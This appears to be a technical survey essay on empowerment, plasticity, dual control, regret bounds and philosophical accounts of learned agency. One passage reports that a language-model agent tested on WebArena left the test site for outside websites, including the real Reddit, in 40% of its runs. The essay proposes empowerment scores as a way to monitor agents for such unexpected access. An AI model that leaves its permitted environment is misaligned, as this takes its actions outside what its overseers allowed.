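Salge and colleagues also proposed that empowerment prepares an agent for a range of later tasks. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a limited version of this. With finitely many states, and later rewards drawn from a distribution that favours no direction, a state's empowerment sets a minimum for how well an agent starting there can adapt to the reward. This guarantee doesn't hold with continuous states, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no adaptation. For instance, an agent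 might be able to choose among millions of positions so close together that they all earn nearly the same reward.

### Influence and the ability to reach goals

Another approach counts the goals that someone could reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from the idea that a person's power is the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. For each goal g, they estimate the probability C(g) that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

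log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals, and an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success. Someone certain to reach any of four goals has a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt had only a 50% chance and ζ were 2, their power would be zero bits.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare this with empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. There is also a board of seven switches that serve none of the goals. A robot decides which part of the environment responds to the person.

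| What the robot allows | Person's empowerment | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The switches work and the goals are blocked | 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits | None |
| The goals work and the switches are frozen | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | All four |

If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps, which makes 512 possible histories. If the goals work, the person can reach one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose working switches over working goals, and the person would be unable to get anything they want.

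Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove a guarantee in the other direction. If the goals are mutually exclusive, a person's ability to attain them sets a minimum for their empowerment. For two goals, each attainable with probability 0.9, the minimum is 0.53 bits. The proof uses the fact that empowerment is always at least as large as *goal revelation*, which is how much someone watching could learn about which goal the person was pursuing.

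People can fail to get what they want even when goal revelation is high. Suppose someone rewires an interface so that pursuing either of two goals produces the result meant for the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring can infer the person's goal as well as before, but a person who acts as before now always fails. Mutual information is the same after any such relabelling, which is also why the mouse's empowerment was equal at success rates of 0.25 and 0.75.

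Simulations of 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, compared the measures in less contrived cases. States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and attainment guaranteed 0.274 bits. In 57.8% of the environments, which had 50 states each, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. The setup made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired.

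The goal-based measure also has weaknesses. It needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the measure could exploit the choice of list. It still seems the better starting point for deciding whether an assistant leaves people able to do what they want, because the score is high only if they can attain some of the listed goals. Empowerment is easier to apply when nobody knows what the goals are.

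In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) also define power by what an agent could achieve, and they use the definition in theorems about when optimal agents seek power. They object that empowerment depends on an arbitrarily chosen number of steps. For example, if a mouse can jump left or right from a central square but must return to the centre on the next step, its empowerment at the centre is 1 bit over any odd number of steps and zero over any even number.

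Neither kind of measure accounts for effects on others when it is applied to one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that maximise one person's effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of the generated environments.

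### Estimates for language-model agents

Exact calculation is impractical for an agent that reads and writes text, because it rarely sees the same words twice. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate effective empowerment from records of an agent's behaviour. They collect many examples of a situation, the action that followed and the situation a random number of steps later. They then train networks to score how well the later situation fits the earlier one, both with and without information about the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how many bits of information the action provides about the later situation. The networks compare numerical summaries of the text, so they can treat differently worded descriptions of a situation as the same.

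Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The estimates put states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they paraphrased the grid world's descriptions, simple counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for their method.

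The agents had a variety of goals, which matters because an agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however capable it was. Across models and prompts, agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding obstacles or disks made agents use less of the influence the environment allowed, and their rewards also fell.

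They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but no clear relationship on the shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right pages. When they pooled the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still stronger than for simpler measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was.

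The method also identified some important actions without labels marking them as important. In a modified version of the shopping administration site, agents had to find a username and password before they could use the main panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues propose using such scores to monitor agents for actions that give them unexpected access.

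High scores can also come from incompetence. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, estimated empowerment rose with model size in the airline tasks, from 0.59 for the smallest of three Qwen models to 0.74 for the largest. In the retail tasks, it fell with model size. Each model failed at least 93% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. These messages depended on the agents' actions, so the method counted them as influence.

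On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B did badly at the tasks but had about as much estimated empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This makes the empowerment estimate a poor measure of its ability at the tasks, but anyone monitoring the agent for unexpected influence would want to know that it left the site.

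## Measuring learning and its cost in control

An agent may have a lot of influence without knowing how to use it. It has to try its actions to learn what they do, and trying them can disturb what it is supposed to keep steady. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) traces the study of this conflict to Feldbaum in 1960. Feldbaum called it *dual control*, because an input both steers a system and reveals how the system responds. In this work, control means regulation. A newer account compares control in the sense of influence with *plasticity*, the amount of information that an agent's observations carry into its later actions.

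### Probing an unknown system

Suppose a room is one degree too warm, and a controller can turn a dial by an amount u. This changes the temperature by bu degrees, where b is equally likely to be 1 or −1 because someone may have wired the dial backwards. The deviation from the target starts at x₀ = 1, and after the first input it is x₁ = x₀ + bu₀. The controller acts twice, and its cost is x₁² + x₂².

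A controller that minimises only the next squared error averages (1 + u)² and (1 − u)², which gives 1 + u². This is smallest when u is zero, so the controller does nothing. The deviation stays at 1 and the controller learns nothing about b, so it faces the same choice again. Over two steps, its total squared error is 2.

A controller that looks two steps ahead can turn the dial by 0.1. The deviation becomes either 1.1 or 0.9, which reveals b, and the second input can then cancel the deviation. The average total cost is 1.01. Any nonzero first input u gives an average total cost of 1 + u², so smaller inputs are better, but with an input of zero the cost returns to 2.

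Probes cannot be this small if random disturbances also affect the room. Suppose each step adds a disturbance drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A probe of size u, for u up to 1, then reveals b with probability u, because the disturbance alone could have caused a small shift. With these disturbances, doing nothing costs 3 on average. A probe of size 1 always reveals b and lowers the average cost to 2.67, but the best probe, about 0.59, lowers it to 2.45. That probe has a 41% chance of revealing nothing about b, so the best controller does not gather all the information it could.

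### Certainty equivalence and caution

A simpler approach, called *certainty equivalence*, is to act as if the current estimate were correct. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) describe it as the simplest and most widely used policy in control problems with hidden information.

A certainty-equivalent controller can do much worse than leaving the dial alone. Suppose earlier evidence has raised the probability that b = 1 to 0.75. The average value of b is then 0.5, so the controller turns the dial by −2 to cancel a deviation of 1. If b is 1, the deviation becomes −1, and if b is −1, it becomes 3. The squared error averages 3, compared with 1 if the controller does nothing.

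A *cautious* controller accounts for the uncertainty by making a smaller correction. In this example, the best input for a single step is −0.5, with an average cost of 0.75. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that such a controller is optimal when only one step remains, but that it never acts in order to learn, which is called *probing*. Probing can help only if at least two steps remain, because the information has to improve a later action.

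In some problems, certainty equivalence is exactly optimal. Suppose a thermostat has an exact model of how its heater affects the room but a noisy sensor. If the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, turning up the heater changes the real temperature and the estimate by the same amount. No input makes the estimate more accurate, so there is no reason to probe. Bar-Shalom and Tse called this the absence of a dual effect, and argued that certainty equivalence is optimal for linear-quadratic problems if and only if there is no dual effect.

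Derpich and Yüksel later gave a counterexample to the "only if" part, in which inputs affect the accuracy of the estimate but certainty equivalence is still optimal, according to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026). The same paper examines how sensor noise that depends on the state restores a reason to probe. For instance, a robot whose camera works better in good light can learn more by moving towards a lamp.

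Wang and colleagues study when information is worth having in a simple model, y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. The controller chooses the input u and observes y, but does not know θ. Its belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. After the input, the variance becomes P/(1 + Pu²). If P is 1, an input of 1 halves the variance, while an input of zero leaves it unchanged.

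The input therefore always affects what the controller learns, but this need not affect its expected future cost, J(m, P). Wang and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the expected future cost is independent of the input exactly when J solves a heat equation,

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

For example, J = m² + P solves it. Learning reduces P but makes m vary more, and the two effects cancel on average. J = P does not solve it, so a controller with this future cost benefits from learning.

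The gain may still be too small to justify a probe. Suppose the controller has two attempts to match its input to θ, incurs a cost of (u − θ)² on each, and starts with m = 0. Its expected total cost is u² + P + P/(1 + Pu²), where u is the first input. If P is 1 or less, the best first input is zero, the same as under certainty equivalence. If P is 4, the expected total cost is 8 under certainty equivalence and 5.75 with a probe of about 0.87.

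Over many steps, even this model generally has no exact formula for the best policy, so most researchers use approximations. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee, rather than an average over beliefs, for linear systems with one input. The controller knows only a set of possible effects of its input, but whichever is correct, its expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. The controller may choose its input at random, but the input's average square must reach a minimum that grows with the deviation. If the system settles fast enough by itself, the minimum is zero and the controller does not need to act.

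### The price of learning a linear system

Regret here means the extra control cost that a learning controller accumulates over a long run, compared with a controller that knows the system. Consider a linear system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where w is random noise and the controller knows neither A nor B. The controller repeatedly estimates A and B, applies certainty equivalence, and adds random noise with variance σ² to its inputs so that it keeps learning.

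*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows how much noise to add. Over T steps, the noise itself costs about Tσ². The error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/(σ√T), and the extra cost per step is proportional to the square of this error, which adds about 1/σ² over the run. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≈ Tσ² + 1/σ².

The regret is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, and it is then proportional to √T. For 10,000 steps, the best noise variance is 0.01 and each term is 100. With ten times that variance, the noise would add 1,000 to the regret and the estimation errors 10. In an earlier method, estimation errors added regret in proportion to their size, not their square, so the regret grew as T^(2/3), which is about 464 for the same run. The controller does not need to know T in advance, because it can reduce the variance as 1/√t while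 it runs.

With regret of this size, the average regret per step falls as the run gets longer. In these units, it is 0.02 over 10,000 steps and 0.002 over a million. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) proves that no method can improve on the √T rate in general. The best possible regret grows as √(d_u² d_x T) for a system with d_u inputs and d_x state variables, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret. Exploring by adding random noise therefore achieves the best possible rate. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Additive Exploration* (2023) extends the √T rate to systems whose state the controller cannot observe directly.

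These guarantees require the certainty-equivalent controller to stabilise the real system, which it does if uncertainty about the system is small enough. Otherwise it can fail to, as in the example of the dial that might be wired backwards. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* addresses this by directing exploration at the parameters that prevent certainty equivalence from being stable.

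The added noise also matters because good regulation can hide information about the system. For example, in a system with one state variable, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, a controller that always sets u = −0.5x produces data that fit a = 1 and b = 1 as well as a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, since on average half the deviation remains after each step in both cases. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) warns that a certainty-equivalent controller without exploration may never collect the data that would reveal its errors.

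The paper also shows that if the cost function does not penalise some inputs, the controller can limit regret to a power of log T, even though it never identifies the whole system. In the system with one state variable, for example, the best rule when inputs are not penalised is u = −(a/b)x, which cancels the entire deviation. The controller needs to know only the ratio a/b, and if it has the ratio wrong, part of the deviation remains and reveals the error.

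### Plasticity and its limit

Regret depends on a task, but an agent can respond to its observations without having one. To measure this, Abel and colleagues use the same directed information that measures influence, but from observations to actions. If each action comes before the observation at that step, the plasticity over n steps is

Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁),

where each term is the information that past observations add about the next action. If a light shows a new coin toss at every step and a mouse sets a lever to match it, the mouse has a plasticity of 1 bit per step. If the mouse ignores the light, its plasticity is zero.

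They also generalise directed information to parts of a run. For example, one can measure how the observations from steps 3 to 5 influence the actions from steps 2 to 20. This version conditions on earlier events, so that something before both periods does not count as influence between them.

Agents and environments have the same formal structure, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, each is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Bob has more chips, he can make more different bets, which gives Alice more to respond to. Empowerment here is measured for a particular agent, not maximized over policies.

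A conservation law leads to the main result. Massey and Massey proved that the total information shared by two sequences is the sum of the directed information each way. This total cannot exceed what either sequence can hold, so over the same periods

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(n_O log₂|O|, n_A log₂|A|),

where n_O and n_A are the numbers of observations and actions in those periods, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. With two of each, the limit over ten steps is 10 bits. A period from step a to step b includes both ends, so its length in Abel and colleagues' bound is b − a + 1. One preprint gives b − a, which cannot be right, because it would make the limit zero for a single step, when an agent can already have 1 bit of empowerment.

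Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. A coin toss controls the light in the first room, the lever controls it in the last, and the lever's influence gradually increases in between. Suppose there are five rooms and each lever has an on and an off position.

| Room | Chance that the lever decides | Greatest possible empowerment per step | Greatest possible plasticity per step |
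|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 25% | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 3 | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 5 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The mouse achieves the greatest plasticity by setting the lever to match the last light it saw. In the fifth room, the light shows only what the mouse did, so the mouse has nothing new to respond to.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi (2026) reports from a talk by Abel that an agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can increase both, and that the two conflict only near the limit. The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same periods, so the mouse could spend an hour responding to lights in the first room and the next hour controlling them in the fifth.

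In small experiments, Abel and colleagues gave Q-learning agents a choice between two slot machines. Agents that chose at random more often had lower plasticity, and those that always chose at random had none. Agents that began with optimistic estimates of the payouts had more empowerment than agents that began with pessimistic ones, because the pessimistic agents tended to stick to one machine.

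The psychologist Alison Gopnik said the first result was counterintuitive, because random choices are a way of exploring. Abel replied that effective exploration requires influence first, to produce different outcomes, and then plasticity, to respond to them. The dial is an example, because the probe is useful only if the second input depends on its result.

### Why plasticity does not isolate learning

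Plasticity includes every way observations affect actions. If a room is equally likely to be warm or cold at each step, a thermostat has a plasticity of 1 bit per step, even though its rule never changes.

The measure can also miss learning completely. In a deterministic environment, an agent's past actions determine everything it has observed, so its observations provide no further information about its next action. A mouse that learns its way through a fixed maze therefore has zero plasticity by this measure.

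In the dial example, the controller's plasticity depends on how the model treats b. If the model treats b as a coin toss, the probing controller has a plasticity of 1 bit, because the first reading reveals b and the second input depends on it. If b is fixed at 1 but the controller does not know this, the controller takes the same steps and learns the same fact, but its plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues also define plasticity over a set of environments, as the highest value in the set. For a set containing one environment with b = 1 and one with b = −1, this is still zero, because plasticity is zero in both.

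The mirror result implies a matching problem for empowerment. A deterministic agent's observations determine its actions, so its actual empowerment is zero. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Applied to actual values, this condition would exclude every deterministic chess program. Applying it to the greatest possible values instead would make even a hard-wired thermostat an agent.

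Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's choice of policy, or its internal state, instead of its actions. A thermostat that follows one policy forever then has zero plasticity. But the result depends on which policies the agent is said to choose from. If they are only "always heat" and "never heat", the thermostat changes policy every time the room crosses 19 degrees. Measuring the influence on internal state has a similar problem, because a device that only stores its last reading would also score above zero.

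They also argue that a version based on internal state would solve the problem with deterministic environments. By the seventh step, an agent that can remember only five observations has forgotten some of what it saw, so the environment may look random to it. This solution works only if the probabilities represent the agent's own uncertainty. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic and the modeller knows their starting state, nothing in the model is uncertain, so every mutual information is zero.

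*Artificial Agency Program* proposes reporting plasticity together with a measure of updating, such as the change in an agent's parameters or the number of learning steps. High plasticity without updates would then indicate that the agent merely reacts. This test classifies a thermostat correctly, but if the measure of updating counts only changes to weights, the test would also classify a coding assistant that learns from its notes as merely reacting.

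Choosing different periods can also help separate learning from reaction. Abel suggested in the talk that a language model may have high plasticity within one context window but none over weeks or months if its weights do not change. However, a long gap between observations and actions does not guarantee that the agent remembered anything. During a cold spell, yesterday's temperature helps predict how a thermostat will behave today because today's weather is similar. Directed information can count this as influence even if the thermostat has no memory. An experimenter could change yesterday's readings at random to check whether they affect today's behavior. As Hadi reports, Abel acknowledged that information and causation can differ, and mentioned that a colleague, Jonathan Richens, has been thinking about a more explicitly causal version of the tension.

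### An agent that maximises plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to compute a policy that maximises plasticity in an MDP. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the discounted value of what follows. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max E[log₂(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)],

where s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state, a′ is the next action and the maximum is over policies π. The probability q is π averaged over the possible new states. Suppose two new states are equally likely. If the agent responds to each with a different action, q is 0.5 for both actions and the immediate gain is 1 bit. If it responds to both in the same way, the gain is zero.

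Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation leads to a unique solution, and that a deterministic policy can achieve the maximum. Their algorithm has to choose the agent's responses to all possible new states together, because each response affects q. Four actions and ten possible new states give more than a million combinations, so the algorithm discards those that cannot be best.

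In a test with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and, as we would expect from a deterministic policy, no empowerment. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge to one of two rooms. In one room its moves worked reliably, and in the other every move took it to a random square. It headed for the random room, where it always had something new to react to but could not get better at predicting it.

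The result is still preliminary. The algorithm needs to know the transition probabilities, and it does not exactly maximise the directed information that Abel and colleagues use. In the two-state test, policies with equal value under the equation differed in total plasticity. Lucas and Precup hope eventually to balance plasticity against empowerment and reward, which would give an agent a reason to leave the random room.

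*Artificial Agency Program* instead proposes rewarding *learning progress*, the improvement in an agent's predictions after it updates its model. In the random room this reward would disappear, because no update would make the next square easier to predict. The paper also hypothesises that when updates and memory use up limited resources, agents will tend to become less plastic and put more effort into prediction and selective control.

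### Two different trade-offs

In dual control, the agent accepts a higher cost now in return for lower costs later. The task determines how much information is worth, and the trade-off fades as the agent learns the system. The tension between plasticity and empowerment involves no task or costs. It arises from a limit on how much information an agent and its environment can exchange in a given period, and experience does not raise that limit.

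More plasticity can come with better or worse regulation. The controller that probes the dial has more plasticity than the one that does nothing, and it regulates the room better. But a mouse that wants to keep a light on can do so perfectly in the fifth room with zero plasticity, while no amount of plasticity will help it in the first room. Regret only measures performance so far, so a controller with low regret may be unable to adapt to a later change.

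### When the best agents never stop learning

The √T result assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose instead that the dial's wiring reverses without warning, on average once every 100 steps, while disturbances keep pushing the room away from its target. A controller that knows the current wiring cancels each deviation at the next step. If it stops checking the wiring, the same rule doubles each deviation after a reversal. The controller therefore has to keep learning, and each reversal adds to its regret, which grows in proportion to T, not √T.

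*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as a search through a set of basic policies, called a *basis*. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member of the basis. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if the best of the agents under consideration never stop learning.

If the basis contains two rules, u = −x for normal wiring and u = x for reversed wiring, the dial is not a continual problem when the wiring is fixed, because the best controller can find the right rule and keep it. The dial is a continual problem when the wiring keeps reversing. But if the basis also contained the best possible rule for working out the wiring from recent readings and acting on it, the controller could follow that one rule from the start. It would then count as having stopped learning, even though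 it would behave the same as it did with the two-rule basis.

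## Deciding whether learned control belongs to the agent

In this section, control means ownership, which a hard-wired thermostat arguably lacks. Räz argues that agency requires control, that control requires an agent to own the mechanism behind its actions, and that an agent can acquire ownership only by learning. Räz concludes that nothing is an agent unless it has learned.

Räz applies this conclusion to people too, saying that they are not agents at birth and become agents by acting on the world and noticing how it responds. This thin notion of agency does not require consciousness, explicit intentions or reasons, so a simple machine could have a little agency.

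The third step draws on the philosophy of responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Whether a mechanism is someone's own depends on how they came to have it, so two people who now think alike can differ in responsibility. On this account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. Räz keeps the condition about how the mechanism was acquired but drops the requirement of taking responsibility, which a simple machine could not meet. The application to machines comes from Dennett, whom Räz credits with the idea that designers gradually hand over control to an artificial agent as it learns, even in a deterministic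 world.

### Projective simulation and the invasion game

Räz explores the thesis with *projective simulation*, a model of a learning agent that Briegel and De las Cuevas introduced in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011). The agent's memory is a network of *clips*, remembered fragments of experience such as the sight of an arrow or a step to the left. An observation activates one clip, which activates a neighbour at random, and this random walk continues until it reaches a clip that triggers an action. Each link has a weight, and the probability of following a link is its weight divided by the total weight of all links leaving the same clip.

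Räz's example of a program that must block an attacker comes from the *invasion game* of Briegel and De las Cuevas. In each round, the attacker shows an arrow and then moves one door to the left or right, and the defender must move to the same door. In the simplest version, each arrow's clip has one link to "go left" and one to "go right", and all the links start with a weight of 1.

When the attacker shows a left arrow, the defender therefore goes left with probability 1/2. If this blocks the attack, a reward adds 1 to the weight of the link the defender used, and the probability of going left at the next left arrow rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. After eight rewards it is 9/10. Earning eight rewards takes about 11 left arrows on average, because early guesses often fail.

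The agent can also reconsider a response before it acts. Its memory records whether each response to an arrow was rewarded the last time, and the agent can reject a response that is not recorded as rewarded and repeat the walk. If the correct link has a probability of 2/3, allowing two walks raises the chance of a correct move to 1 − (1/3)², or 8/9. More advanced versions combine old clips into new ones, which lets the agent try out episodes that never happened. *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency* (Homeyer and Lini, 2015) treats this ability to project as central to agency, whereas Räz's argument requires only weights that change with experience.

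### Learned, built-in and random responses

Räz compares the learner with the hard-wired defender, which blocks every attack, and with a random defender, which ignores the arrows and blocks half of them. Räz denies agency to the random defender too, because it is only a random generator.

The learner starts out no better than the random defender. Räz does not count its first moves as actions either, because they result from chance and from weights the designers set. After training, its weights reflect what worked, and its moves count as very rudimentary actions. Räz gives no threshold for this change. One could measure the change by the share of the weights that came from experience, which for the left arrow is 1/3 after one reward and 8/10 after eight.

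After 250 rounds, the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. The hard-wired defender now fails every time, and the random defender still blocks half of the attacks. One learner's success rate falls from over 90% to under 10%, then returns to its earlier level with more training.

How quickly a learner recovers depends on how much it forgets. At the end of each round, the weight h of every link changes to

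h − γ(h − 1) + λ,

where λ is 1 if the agent has just used the link and earned a reward, and 0 otherwise. The forgetting rate γ pulls every weight back towards 1. A learner that never forgets can become almost perfect, but old rewards then hold it back. With eight rewards on the old link, it needs about 32 showings of an arrow, on average, before it is as likely to respond correctly as not. With 100 rewards, it needs about 620.

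While the arrows keep their meaning, forgetting limits how often the learner succeeds. According to an approximate formula from Briegel and De las Cuevas, success levels off at about 96% when γ is 0.02 and at about 83% when γ is 0.1. In return, a link that stops earning rewards loses half its extra weight in about 34 rounds at the lower rate and about seven at the higher.

Räz requires more than adaptation for agency. He also describes a cleverer hard-wired defender, which repeats its last response to an arrow if that response worked and switches if it failed. It therefore recovers from the reversal after one mistake per arrow. Räz denies it agency because its designers specified its response to every possible history, whereas real learning requires a change in the function that produces the output.

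This distinction is hard to maintain. The learner's update rule is fixed too, and together with the starting weights it determines the probability of every response after every possible history. Briegel and De las Cuevas mention an alternative rule that moves the probability of a response halfway to 1 after a success and halfway to 0 after a failure. If the rule moved it all the way, the learner would behave exactly like the clever hard-wired defender. The clever defender's rule works whichever way the arrows point, so its designers did not need to know what the arrows meant. This weakens Räz's other objection, that the designers anticipated what would happen. Plasticity does not distinguish learners from hard-wired defenders any better, because even the simplest hard-wired defender responds fully to the arrows.

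### When built-in answers run out

Räz also argues that learning becomes a practical necessity in complicated environments. Suppose a designer wants to store the best route through every possible maze. If each square can be open or a wall, even a 5-by-5 grid has about 34 million arrangements. A learner only has to find a route through the maze it is in.

Learning is difficult here because the reward comes only at the end, after many moves that did not help. A version of projective simulation handles this by making each link "glow" when the agent uses it. The glow fades with every step, and when the agent reaches the goal, each link's share of the reward depends on how much glow remains. Räz reports an experiment by Melnikov, Makmal and Briegel in which the average number of steps to the goal fell from several hundred to around 15, compared with 14 for the shortest route. The best setting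 let 7% of the glow fade at each step, so a move ten steps before the last earned about half as much credit as the last. When the glow did not fade at all, every move in the long first run earned the same credit, and the agent still needed over 800 steps after 100 runs.

The experiment shows that an agent can find a good route that nobody gave it. But a huge table of routes is not the only alternative to learning, since a short path-finding program could solve any of these mazes from a map. Räz describes the hard-wired competitor as a naive implementation. The practical case for learning is strongest where designers cannot supply a map.

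Suppose now that the arrows can point in four directions and each has a colour that never appears again. The basic learner treats every arrow as new, so it is right only a quarter of the time, however long it plays. A learner that can form a clip for "left arrow of any colour" can learn the correct response. Räz concludes that in this environment, only a learner that can generalise is a candidate for agency. He acknowledges that the designers still have to supply the categories of colour and direction.

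Speed can have the same effect. The basic learner takes about 100 rounds to reach its highest success rate. If it took 300 times as long to think, the meaning of the arrows might change before it had learned anything. Two defenders with identical responses could then differ in agency because one thinks faster. Räz's kind of agency therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent, since the slow defender could learn against a slower attacker.

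### Whether a random choice can be the agent's own

Projective simulation chooses its actions by a random walk, which may seem to leave the choice to chance. Räz tries to keep the thesis independent of this issue and notes that the model can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world. The philosopher Thomas Müller and the physicist Hans Briegel address the issue directly in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (2018), where they use the model to argue that free agency is possible in a world with more than one possible future.

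Müller and Briegel use "free agency" to mean a capacity that people share with many animals and that is less demanding than free will. A cat that sits on a keyboard to get attention is acting, and its owner may try to teach it not to, whereas a cat that sheds hair on a carpet is merely behaving. Müller and Briegel require a free agent to make a causal difference, to be capable of more than rigid responses, to vary its behaviour in the moment and to adapt through learning. Its behaviour must also make sense for the agent. An agent that meets the other conditions can meet this one by acting on its own considerations and developing them in a meaningful way over time. Räz argues only that learning is necessary for agency, whereas Müller and Briegel also offer sufficient conditions.

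Their example is a cat on the floor beside a sunny desk where its owner is typing. The cat first recalls how warm the desk feels. It then either jumps onto the desk or recalls getting attention when it disturbed its owner. After the second memory, it either jumps or recalls being brushed off the desk. After the third, it either walks away or returns to the first memory. If both options are equally likely at each point, the cat jumps with probability 6/7 and walks away with probability 1/7.

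In his replay argument, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines running the same situation many times. In 100 replays, the cat would jump about 86 times and walk away about 14 times. These results look like tosses of a weighted coin, so neither outcome seems to be up to the cat.

Müller and Briegel reply that the comparison leaves out what happens between the observation and the action. If the cat walks away, it does so after recalling that its owner brushed it off the desk, and the cat's own past formed that memory and the links to it. They add that the immediate alternative to jumping is to consider the matter further, not to walk away. They concede that nothing fully explains why the cat did one thing rather than the other.

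This is a good answer to the charge that a random action cannot be explained. It adds to Räz's account by describing how a single action, not just a general tendency, can come from an agent's own history. But it does not show that ownership needs real chance. A computer could run the same network using a deterministic program that produces random-looking numbers, and the cat's memory of being brushed off the desk would explain its walking away equally well.

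Müller and Briegel (2018) claim only that free agency and indeterminism are compatible, so their argument does not require real chance. In their book *Projective Simulation in Action*, Briegel and Müller (2025) give chance a larger role, treating indeterminism as a key resource for agency in general. They also describe agents as persisting physical entities with active capacities and extend the model to quantum mechanics. They present this as a coherent account of agency within modern science, but such an account need not settle what human agency actually depends on.

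### Designers who choose the rule, and manipulators who use it

One objection to Räz is that a learner's designers still choose its possible actions, its learning rule and what earns a reward. Anyone who knows these and what the arrows mean can predict what the defender will learn. If designers control the hard-wired defender by writing its links, they seem to control the learner almost as completely by choosing its rewards.

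Räz accepts that designers choose the basic model's structure and learning rule, but replies that they can leave more to the agent. The version that generalises adds to its own network, and Müller and Briegel mention versions that adjust their own learning parameters. Designers can also rely less on rewards. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learned to tell apart situations that looked the same, using only the accuracy of their predictions. These agents could then work out how to reach any target observation, though something still has to set the target.

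This process cannot continue until the agent has chosen everything, because a rule for changing the learning rule also has to come from somewhere. People did not choose their own capacity to learn either. The thesis is therefore plausible only if owning part of a mechanism can be enough for some agency, and Räz treats control as a matter of degree. Designers who build a learner also give up some control over its responses. To hard-wire the correct links, they would have to know what the arrows mean, whereas the same learning rule produces opposite responses when the arrows have opposite meanings.

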